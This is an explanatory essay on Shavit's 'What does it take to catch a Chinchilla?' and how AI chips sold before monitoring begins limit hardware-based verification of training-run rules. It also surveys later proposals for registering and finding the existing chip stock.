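# How Shavit's "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" handles AI chips already in circulation

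## How the scheme works and why it must know every chip

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. These chips are expensive, need a lot of power and cooling, and come from a small number of factories, so governments could enforce rules on AI training by monitoring the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this, both for regulators overseeing companies and for states checking each other's compliance with an international agreement. The title refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, presented in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Chinchilla's training is one of the paper's examples of a run that inspectors would have to catch.

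In Shavit's scheme, the Prover owns the chips and must show that it has followed the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it has. A rule might cap the computation used to train a model, forbid certain training data, or require approval before a model exceeds a certain score on a test of dangerous skills. Shavit assumes that the Prover will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and that it may be able to use a state's hackers.

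The scheme covers only AI chips, meaning data-centre processors with fast links to other chips. The links on NVIDIA's H100 carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for the company's RTX 4090 gaming card. Large training runs depend on that speed, so Shavit thinks the Verifier doesn't need to monitor personal computers.

### Snapshots and transcripts

A large neural network does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips. Each training step updates the weights, so each chip holds part of the network's current state. The first part of the scheme records this state. At random times, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would briefly freeze the chip and save a copy of its weights, called a weight snapshot, to storage that the Prover keeps. The firmware would also compute a hash of the snapshot, a short string that identifies the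 data without revealing them. It would either store the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The weights stay secret, but the Prover cannot later hand over different ones, because their hash would not match.

Snapshots must be taken at random times, because a Prover who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each one. They must also be rare, because when one chip stops to take a snapshot, the others in the run may have to wait for it. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average.

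This works only if the chip actually runs the logging firmware. Shavit proposes that makers build chips that start only with signed firmware, and that they sign only versions that log. A chip could then send a cryptographically signed statement of which firmware it is running, which is called remote attestation. These protections may deter most companies, but they will not stop a determined state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can bypass them.

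The scheme therefore includes physical inspections. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so an inspector holding the chip can probably detect them. The inspector works at the data centre, or at a neutral site if the Prover prefers to ship the server there. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one the Verifier asked for, reads the logged hashes, and looks for tampering. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less confident about the hardware. They judge the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and they note that individual researchers on low budgets have broken the hardware protections of leading companies.

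Shavit also concedes that firmware has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so for now some chips would have to go without logging. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor.

An inspector can learn very little from a snapshot alone, because it is a long list of numbers that doesn't show what model they belong to or how long training had gone on. The second part of the scheme therefore requires the Prover to keep a training transcript for every run, containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals. Small runs need transcripts too, because nobody can tell from a snapshot how large the run was. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the Prover must produce the transcript that explains it.

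Repeating the whole run as a check would take as much computation as the original training. Shavit borrows a method that needs less from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. The Verifier picks a few short segments of the transcript, retrains each one on the stated data from the saved weights at its start, and compares the result with the saved weights at its end. The two should match except for small differences caused by hardware noise. This would happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The Prover first hands over only hashes, then supplies the real files inside the cluster, which reports a pass or a fail. The Verifier can use the same cluster to check the run against the rules.

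Shavit left open how to protect this check against forged transcripts. Here the Prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than it used on the run, so the problem looks harder than the one Jia and colleagues tried to solve, which itself has no secure solution. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can build a provably robust proof-of-learning scheme without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced tests that catch the known attacks and can add as little as 1.3% to the computation a run needs, though they call these tests heuristic. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, present a faster way to certify a run, which they tried on models of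 up to two billion weights.

### The chain of guarantees

Shavit joins the parts into a chain, which runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to train a large rule-breaking model has to use chips that the Verifier knows about.
2. Those chips log weight snapshots now and then, and the Prover must report each one along with hashes of the transcript that explains it.
3. If the Prover hides the logs of every chip in the run, the Verifier will very probably find out, because it will physically inspect at least one of them.
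4. If the Prover submits a false transcript, the transcript check will expose it.
5. If the transcript is true and the run broke the rules, the Verifier can see that it did.

Every step from the second onward starts with a chip that the Verifier can identify and ask to see. An untracked chip is missing from the Verifier's list, so no inspector will read its log. Better firmware or a better transcript check cannot make up for this. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what known computing clusters do from ruling out hidden ones, and observe that a regime is about as reliable at catching violations as its weakest part. This is because a violator trying to avoid detection will choose the route where it is least likely.

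### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough, so the Verifier draws a random sample large enough to include one with the probability it wants. Shavit's formula for the required sample, written here in two steps, is

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

with

$$q = \frac{H\,(1-e^{-fT_m})}{a\,T\,C}$$

where

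- $s$ is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- $q$ is the chance that a single inspection finds an incriminating snapshot;
- $p$ is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants;
- $H$ is the size of the training run, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations);
- $a$ is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day;
- $T$ is the length of the run in days;
- $C$ is the number of chips the Prover owns;
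- $f$ is the average number of snapshots each chip logs per day;
- $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

A run of size $H$ that lasts $T$ days needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a random draw from $C$ chips hits one of them with probability $H/(aTC)$. That chip is useful only if it has logged a snapshot, and the chance that it logged at least one during the monitoring period is $1-e^{-fT_m}$. The product of these two probabilities is $q$, the chance that a single inspection succeeds. The logarithms in the formula convert $q$ into the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance of missing every time to $1-p$. The factor $T_m/T$ lowers that number for runs that span several monitoring periods, because inspectors then get several chances to catch them.

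PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, needed $2.56\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Shavit assumes an H100 performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ a day, so a run of that size takes about 29,600 H100-days. To finish in 30 days, the Prover needs about 988 chips. If it owns 100,000 chips, all of them listed, a random draw picks one from the run a little under 1% of the time. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip logs an average of three in a month and has a 95% chance of logging at least one. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.94% chance of detecting the run. For a 90% chance of detection, the Verifier has to inspect about 244 chips a month, or roughly 3,000 a year, which is 3% of the stock.

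The number of samples inspectors need rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the training run they want to catch. With the same 100,000 chips, they would need about 13,300 samples a year to catch a run the size of Chinchilla, which took less than a quarter of PaLM's computation, but only 60 for a projected run of $1.27\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Chip stocks and training runs have both grown considerably since then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly 200 times PaLM. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI alone had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With those two figures in the formula, each H100-equivalent counted as one chip and everything else unchanged, inspectors would need only about 20 samples a month,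 so sampling remains practical despite growth at the frontier.

The Verifier can't prove a violation from a snapshot of a run's first $H$ operations, because the Prover might have stopped there and stayed within the rule. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold $H$, but a Verifier who wants to catch smaller runs can set $H$ lower.

Shavit also considers whether a violator could evade the sampling by spreading the work differently. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps. The chips are harder to hit, but inspectors get more rounds, so the chance of detection drops by less than 5% even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the run leaves the same number of snapshots on more chips. Collusion is a greater worry, because if several owners each lend a few chips to one run, the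 share of any single owner's chips involved may be tiny. The remedy is to treat all the world's chips as one pool. To catch a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP somewhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

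These calculations all assume that the violator's chips are on the list inspectors draw from. $C$ stands for every chip the Prover owns, but inspectors can sample only the listed ones. If half of the 988 chips in the PaLM example were untracked, with 100,000 still listed, the same 244 inspections would catch the run about 68% of the time instead of 90%. If all 988 were untracked, the chance would be zero however many chips were inspected.

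### The directory for new chips

The third part of the scheme is meant to prevent untracked chips from appearing. Shavit calls for a chip-owner directory that links each chip's unique number to its current owner. The supply chain crosses too many borders for a single Verifier to compile the directory, so an international consortium of governments would do it on behalf of all Verifiers.

The consortium would start tracking chips at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range that efficient AI chips use. The consortium would count their output, for instance with continuous video of key machines, and would learn of new plants by following sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on silicon. Finished wafers then go to other firms, which cut them up and package the chips. There are more of these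 firms than plants, so Shavit wants secure and verifiable transport at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final buyer, the consortium would enter its number in the directory under that buyer's name.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes ways a state might cheat at this stage and finds counterparts in nuclear inspection for most of the remedies. A chip plant might under-report its output, so inspectors could put instruments on its machines, track the materials it buys, and check shipments at the gate. A state might build a secret plant, so intelligence agencies could look for one while inspectors monitor the firms that supply such plants. Chips might disappear in transit, or an owner might falsely claim to have destroyed them, so Baker suggests monitoring shipments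 with cameras and having inspectors present when chips are destroyed.

After the first sale, the directory has to be updated when chips are resold, damaged or lost. Data-centre operators buy most AI chips, and Shavit expects them to manage the reporting without much trouble; the few that individuals buy could be exempt. The snapshot inspections also help verify the directory, because an owner who has sold a chip without reporting it cannot produce it when inspectors select it. Baker adds a rule that sites must hold each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator cannot always explain a missing chip by claiming it has just left the site.

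This kind of random inspection samples from the chip directory, so it can show that a listed chip is missing but not that an unlisted one exists. Shavit's fallback is to search data centres discovered by other means, but this is a weak safeguard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to find, especially as developers learn to spread one run over many sites. Whether the directory is complete therefore depends almost entirely on the factory count and the custody record that follows from it. That works for chips made after monitoring starts, but many had already been sold when Shavit wrote.

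## What the paper says about chips sold before it

Shavit discusses these chips briefly among the scheme's limitations. Makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and many lack the security hardware that the scheme needs. Governments may be unable to retrofit or even find them. These chips may matter less over time because of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for each generation of chips to do more computing than the last. But they can still train models, as can consumer chips, though less efficiently. Shavit writes that these unmonitored sources together set an "implicit lower bound" on the size of training run that the scheme can detect. Shavit hopes that frontier runs, which produce the new abilities society most needs time to adapt to, will still tend to need large numbers of chips that inspectors can monitor.

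When an old chip in a known data centre cannot log snapshots, the Verifier at least knows that it exists, but an inspector learns little about what it has been doing. If nobody knows where a chip is, its security features make no difference.

In the passage on limitations, Shavit puts the existing stock at "hundreds of thousands" of chips. A footnote on the number of inspectors assumes a future stock of ten million, described as more than five times the stock of 2022, which puts the 2022 figure below two million. The two figures are compatible but leave a wide range, and later sales estimates from Epoch AI suggest the stock was in the upper part of it. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA and Google sold about 1.2 million AI chips between January 2022 and March 2023, the month of Shavit's proposal. That excludes other makers and everything sold before 2022. Most of the 1.2 million were NVIDIA A100s,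 which are about a third as fast as an H100, so together the chips had the computing power of roughly 400,000 H100s. Shavit notes that some chips may already have the necessary security features, citing NVIDIA's description of the H100, but H100s and their Chinese-market version, the H800, made up less than a tenth of the estimated sales.

Chips enter the directory at the factory, and the paper contains no procedure for registering chips sold before the scheme began. Shavit does not explain who would register a chip sold in 2021, what would prove ownership, or how anyone would notice an owner who failed to come forward. The first guarantee in the chain, that a violator has to use chips the Verifier knows about, would therefore be false at the start.

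### Partial remedies

Shavit's paper includes several measures that could help with old chips, mostly in passages about other problems. For AI chips that lack the hardware for remote attestation, Shavit suggests permanently joining the chip to a host CPU that can attest, and letting the CPU run the logging. A host CPU is the general-purpose processor that sends an AI chip its work. The join has to be permanent because the owner could otherwise move the chip to a server with an ordinary CPU. An appendix proposes the same treatment for consumer chips, in case people learn to train large models on them, but only if inspectors can detect those chips. The same condition holds for old AI chips and for the add-on monitoring devices that later authors have proposed, because someone has to find a chip before modifying it.

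Makers have probably already signed firmware that does no logging, and a chip that accepts any signed version will accept that too. Its owner could install the logging version for an inspection and go back to the old one afterwards. Shavit therefore wants chips to refuse earlier versions (anti-rollback protection). An owner might also delay the update until just before an inspection, so the chip may have to attest at an earlier date that it is running the new firmware. These measures work only on chips that can check and attest to their firmware, and many old chips cannot.

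For undeclared chips, that leaves Shavit's fallback of searching data centres. Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres gives some idea of how much a search might find. Its researchers use satellite images, building permits, news and company statements, and look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies could do better, but most owners of the sites in the database are not hiding them.

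Old chips are also harder to find this way than new ones. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 megawatts go undetected. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, so a site with 100,000 A100s would draw around 80 megawatts.

The remaining suggestions would reduce the problem but not solve it. Because some chips will have to go unlogged at first, Shavit proposes that Verifiers use their leverage to make owners opt in a larger share over time. Owners could opt in old chips the same way, but a violator would hold back the chips it meant to use. Shavit also urges makers and governments to start early, because security features will cover more chips if they go into production sooner. Governments could improve their tracking of chip sales immediately, since the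 United States and its allies need that anyway to enforce export controls. Starting early would leave fewer chips untracked later, but it would not help with those already sold.

### How large a run untracked chips could hide

Shavit doesn't give a number for the lower bound, but the paper's assumptions are enough to calculate one. The easier case is a run that uses both untracked and listed chips. In the PaLM example, if half the run's chips are untracked, the chance of detection falls from 90% to 68%, and inspectors can restore it by doubling their monthly sample from 244 to 488. If nine-tenths are untracked, the original sample catches the run only about 21% of the time, and inspectors need a sample of about 2,440 a month to restore 90%. In general, when a share $u$ of the run's chips is untracked, the sample must be about $1/(1-u)$ times as large, which grows without limit as $u$ approaches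 one.

The largest run that fits on untracked chips alone is

$$H_{\min} = U\,a\,T$$

where $U$ is the number of untracked chips, $a$ is the number of FLOP each can perform in a day, and $T$ is the length of the run in days. This is the smallest detectable run: below it, a violator need not touch a listed chip. With Shavit's figure of $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP a day for an H100, the bound is as follows.

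| Untracked H100s | Largest hidden run in 90 days (FLOP) | Largest hidden run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7.8\times10^{24}$ | $3.2\times10^{25}$ |
| 4,000 | $3.1\times10^{25}$ | $1.3\times10^{26}$ |
| 16,000 | $1.2\times10^{26}$ | $5.0\times10^{26}$ |
| 100,000 | $7.8\times10^{26}$ | $3.2\times10^{27}$ |

In a year, about 4,000 untracked H100s could thus complete the projected run of $1.27\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which 60 inspections a year would catch if it used listed chips. About 16,000 could match the computation used to train Grok 4, and 100,000 could do more than six times as much. These figures assume, as Shavit does, that chips run at full speed throughout. Real runs are slower, but at 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would still do about two and a half times Grok 4's training computation in a year.

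It would matter even if only a small part of the stock went missing. One per cent of the chips that NVIDIA and Google sold between January 2022 and March 2023 had the computing power of about 4,000 H100s, or around 12,700 A100s.

A violator can also reduce the number of untracked chips it needs by using them only for the last part of a run. Since snapshots from the first $H$ operations prove nothing, it can train a model up to the threshold on listed chips, report the run truthfully, copy the weights to untracked chips and continue in secret. The untracked chips then have to supply only the computation above the threshold, and Shavit's guarantee for runs of at least $2H$ fails completely once they can perform $H$ operations together. For a threshold of $10^{27}$ FLOP, that takes about 32,000 H100s running for a year. If the rule forbids a certain kind of training data, the secret part may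 be much smaller, because the violator can start from a lawful model and add only the forbidden training. Shavit acknowledges that small-scale training and the further training of existing models can do serious harm, but places both outside the scheme.

Consumer chips raise the bound further, though probably not by much. Shavit expects their slow links to make large runs slow and expensive. If that changes, he suggests, governments could regulate the high-capacity network switches needed to connect these chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is about tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside AI chips and check that agreed rules are followed. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably leave consumer chips alone. They doubt there are enough for a stockpile to rival large data centres, and point out that a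 buyer who collected a large share of them would be easy to notice. They believe a census could reduce the computing power of unaccounted-for AI chips to a level comparable to that of such a stockpile, though they think perfect coverage would be very hard to reach.

### Whether old chips fade

The chips of early 2023 have quickly shrunk as a share of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. The 400,000 H100-equivalents sold from January 2022 to March 2023 are 2% of the 20 million sold. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis alone now has nearly four times as much computing power as those chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equal to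 about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

Moore's Law accounts for only part of this. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, is about eight times as fast as an A100, whereas the total grew about fiftyfold. The rest of the growth came from making and selling more chips, so the old ones will keep losing importance at this rate only if buyers keep spending. Epoch AI expects the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, but warns that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year and may not keep rising so fast. It estimates that growth in the computing power added each quarter has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An international agreement to restrain AI development might slow growth further if it gave companies less reason to buy chips, and the old ones would then stay important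 for longer.

Old chips can keep working even as their share of the world total shrinks. AI chips generally last several years, though people in the industry disagree about how many, and many sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in service, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The smallest detectable run depends on how many untracked chips still work and how fast they are, not on their share of the total. For example, a hidden cluster of 4,000 H100s can perform $1.27\times10^{26}$ FLOP in a year regardless of how many other chips exist.

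The existing stock also includes every chip sold until monitoring begins, so it is now much larger than when Shavit wrote. One per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which could perform about $6.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the computation of Grok 4. The older chips' share of the world's computing power starts to shrink only when new chips begin to enter the directory. If that computing power then tripled every year, the older chips would make up about 4% of it after three years, or 12.5% if it only doubled every year.

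How much this fading helps depends on the rule the Verifier wants to enforce. Suppose the rule covers only runs close to the largest of the day, which Shavit suggests may be the ones of greatest concern. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a hidden cluster that could just match today's largest run could supply a fifth of the computation for the largest run next year, and less than 1% in three years.

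Suppose the rule is meant to keep a particular ability, such as writing cyberweapons, out of reach. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for that ability, so old chips can do more each year. If the requirement halved every year, 4,000 untracked H100s could after five years produce a model that would take 128,000 H100s today. Shavit recognises that better algorithms and faster chips will reduce the number of chips needed for any given ability, and proposes adjusting the scheme to catch smaller runs. This works for listed chips, though it requires more inspections, but untracked chips would still set the same limit on how small a run the scheme can detect. If the threshold started at $10^{27}$ FLOP and had to halve every year, after about three years it would fall below what 4,000 hidden H100s can do in a year. From then on, a violator could break the rule using only those chips.

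Aarne and Petrie argue that governing the moving frontier is probably enough. The algorithms that let a small cluster reach a given ability usually make large runs more productive too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against what others do with weaker ones. On this view, a hidden cluster reaching last year's frontier is tolerable because the world has better defences by then.

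The argument is plausible for threats that defenders can reduce by having better AI, such as attacks that exploit software flaws they can find and fix first. It is weaker where an attacker needs only a fixed level of ability and defences take years to build. It also assumes that the most advanced AI keeps improving. Under an agreement that capped the size of training runs, the parties that complied would stop pulling ahead, while hidden chips would become more useful with every improvement in algorithms. Aarne and Petrie themselves want governments to keep reviewing how much unmonitored computing power they allow, and to tighten the limits if smaller clusters prove more dangerous than expected.

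Untracked chips need not be in one place to do a large training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits a run across several sites, could let clusters of around 5,000 chips work together on one. They argue that developers who are free to train large models will mostly use a few big data centres, but that a state cheating on a ban would have good reason to spread the work out. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a near-frontier model on large numbers of home computers, but they treat training across several data centres as an open question.

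If training split across sites works well, four hidden clusters of 5,000 H100s each could together do more computation in a year than was used to train Grok 4, even if slower links between sites cut their speed by a fifth. Each cluster would draw only about 7 megawatts, far below the size at which Epoch AI expects to miss many sites. A Verifier estimating the smallest detectable run therefore has to add up all the untracked chips that a violator could connect, including those in data centres too small to be noticed.

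## Proposals to count and locate the existing stock

Several later authors think governments could find and register most of the chips that Shavit's scheme leaves out. They propose first counting the chips using owners' declarations and chipmakers' records, then searching for any that were missed.

### Declared inventories

The most detailed plan for checking a register of AI chips is in an appendix to Baker's study of nuclear arms control, published the same year as Shavit's paper. Baker offers it as evidence that nuclear inspection methods could be used to check such a register, not as a policy recommendation. Each state would give an international organisation the unique number, specifications and location of every advanced AI chip on its territory. Owners could keep data-centre chips only at declared plants, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, except for short periods in transit.

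Inspectors would make random checks, like those in Shavit's scheme, to find out whether any declared chips had gone missing. To find undeclared chips at a declared site, they would count the chips in the server rooms and read the numbers on some of them. They would also search rooms that supposedly held no chips, compare the building with its declared plans to find any secret rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out during the visit. To find undeclared sites, Baker suggests using satellite images, monitoring who buys data-centre equipment, and gathering tips from people who know about the sites. Inspectors could follow up with challenge inspections, which are visits to specific suspected sites.

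Baker argues that these measures cover every way of keeping many chips at an undeclared location. Either someone made the chips secretly, or they came from declared production and someone moved them from a declared location, since owners have to report where their chips are. Baker counts at least two layers of detection against secret production and movement, at least two more against storing and using chips at undeclared sites, and human sources as a fifth.

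This argument assumes that the first declaration is complete. A chip sold in 2021 left an ordinary factory openly, and if its owner omits it from the first declaration, it has never been at a declared location. It therefore fits neither of Baker's cases. Baker does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the argument. Human sources and the searches for undeclared sites would still apply, so a hidden old chip would face at least three layers of detection instead of five.

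The layers missing for existing chips are also the strongest. Baker judges one combination of measures against hidden chips highly reliable, meaning it seems able to detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time. The combination consists of instruments on chip-making machines, searches for undeclared machines, random checks for missing chips, and a waiting period before disposal. These measures all apply to production or movement, so none would reveal a chip that its owner never declared.

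### A census from records

A Verifier therefore needs something to compare the first declaration with. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and any registers that governments already have. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority of AI chips, house them in a limited number of large data centres, and must keep records for export controls. They would set a low threshold for registration, because managing the register would cost little and governments would already know where small groups of chips were if these later proved more dangerous than expected. After the census, makers could recall some of the chips and add monitoring. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the rest to check that the registered owner still had them and had not connected them into a powerful unregistered cluster.

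Aarne and Petrie do not expect the census to find everything. Governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records, and nobody could conclusively rule out a secret government data centre.

Scher and Thiergart divide the task into locating the chips at a starting date and then monitoring them. States would declare the data centres that hold AI chips, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras and perimeter controls so that none could leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say this needs no new technology, but they expect locating the chips to be quite difficult because millions already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. They think governments could locate "a significant fraction" of them with enough political will, new laws and help from the few companies that make the chips.

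This forecast is more cautious than Aarne and Petrie's, which may partly be because each pair has different chip owners in mind. Concentrated ownership makes it easy to count the chips of large companies that keep honest records. Scher and Thiergart plan for a state that might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules and would try to keep its chips out of such records. They therefore want governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists, for instance by following resales of H100s and requiring large computing providers to report where their AI data centres are. Governments could also offer tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder to arrange.

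The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for halting the development of superhuman AI, has gone furthest in turning these ideas into treaty language. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police forces would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power-use data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

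If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a closely related draft treaty, describes how this would work inside a country. The government would obtain distributors' sales and financial records, interview technicians who build data centres, and require owners to report every cluster above the limit. If it suspected concealment, it would send in the police. International inspectors would oversee the process, but according to the commentary, this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

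### The factory's record

Records can settle a dispute between rival states only if both sides trust them. China and the United States might each doubt figures from the other's chip companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, according to the notes on chip production at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes that the company protect its production records against later tampering.

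The proposal relies on a number that manufacturers burn into each piece of silicon at the factory. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. The factory writes the number by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. A cheat could damage the number by blowing more fuses, but replacing it with another would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with specialised equipment. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC uses such numbers and still has an archive of them.

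TSMC would build a Merkle tree by computing a hash of each number, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash, called the root, remained. It would publish only the root for each batch of chips and keep the numbers secret. If an inspector later found a chip, TSMC could prove that it was in the record by supplying the few hashes needed to recompute the root, about 24 for a record of 16 million chips. An employee or a government that changed any number in the archive after publication would produce a different root.

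The root cannot prove that the archive was complete when TSMC published it. Cankaya considers a gap unlikely, because someone would have had to make unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them, and get TSMC to cooperate without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument weakens as secret chips become more valuable, so it is strongest if TSMC publishes soon. The archive would also omit chips from other manufacturers.

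As Cankaya acknowledges, the record would show which chips TSMC had made, but not where they went. Cankaya describes a method in which every company in the supply chain signs a chip's number when it passes the chip on, but nobody did this for the chips that have already changed hands. The Verifier could still use the record to learn how many chips it had to account for. It could then remove the chips found in a census to get a list of numbers to look for, although some of those chips would have broken down or been scrapped.

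Some of these chips would be held by people who bought them from smugglers. Aarne and Petrie observe that when the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. Cankaya cites a network that American authorities shut down in December 2025. It had used shell companies and false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. At about $31,000 each, the mid-2025 price of an H100 implied by the commentary on the draft treaty, that would be around 5,000 chips. This figure includes chips that never arrived, and Cankaya notes that the case was one of several similar ones within a few months, so it is a poor guide to the total number smuggled.

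A census would probably list a smuggled chip under the shell company that bought it. When that company failed to produce the chip, inspectors would know it was missing and who last owned it on paper, but they would still have to find it.

### How errors in the count grow

Some people favour a simpler agreement, in which each side destroys a fixed share of its chips. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can check what a working chip is doing, but the world would lose the useful work the destroyed chips could have done. Each side would still need to know how many chips the other had. Supporters think intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5%, partly because they expect states to start hiding chips only late, when ordinary records would already exist for most of them. Public estimates are much less precise. SemiAnalysis's and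 Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production differ by 50%.

An error of 5% would do little harm if the agreement required a small cut, but a great deal if it required a large one. Suppose inspectors miss a share $m$ of a state's chips, and the state destroys a share $c$ of those they know about. The number it keeps, divided by the number the agreement intended, is

$$1 + \frac{mc}{1-c}$$

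Suppose a state has 100 chips, hides five of them, and agrees to destroy 90% of its stock. It destroys 85.5 of the 95 chips that inspectors know about and keeps 14.5 instead of 10, which is 45% more than intended. About a third of the chips it keeps are hidden. If the required cut were 50%, hiding five chips would leave the state with 5% more than intended. If it were 99%, the state would keep almost six times as many as intended.

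The same error is large in absolute terms even if nobody destroys anything. Five per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to a million H100s. With an estimate of that accuracy, each side would know roughly how strong the other was, but could not rule out a large secret project.

### Searching for hidden chips

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. First, a state could hide small data centres. By their estimate, 5,000 H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had enough power for such a cluster when they wrote. Second, most data centres do not contain AI chips, and some run classified government networks that states would be reluctant to open to inspectors. Third, few plants make the chips, so governments can follow new ones from the factory, but this does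 not help with chips already sold. Governments can trace those only as far as the paper records lead, and then have to search for the data centres that hold them.

How well such a search works depends on the size of the cluster. On the rough scale given in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. The prospects are unclear at 1,000 chips, and the search would probably be quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest that a cluster inspectors could easily miss could exceed MIRI's own limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, 1,000 of them would pass that limit in about 12 days, and 100 would pass it in under four months.

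However, the same 1,000 chips would need almost 16 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models. Scher and colleagues describe their limit on training as deliberately conservative, since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The limit of 16 H100s per cluster fits this approach, because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. A Verifier willing to set a much higher limit on training could tolerate more missed clusters.

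Baker and colleagues consider clusters of thousands of chips, and they separate clusters hidden inside known data centres from those elsewhere. Inspectors already visit the known sites and can look for extra chips there. To find the other clusters, they rely largely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images and public information as a supplement. They note that even if makers built chips that blocked forbidden work, governments would first have to find the chip plants and perhaps the older clusters, probably by these less technical methods.

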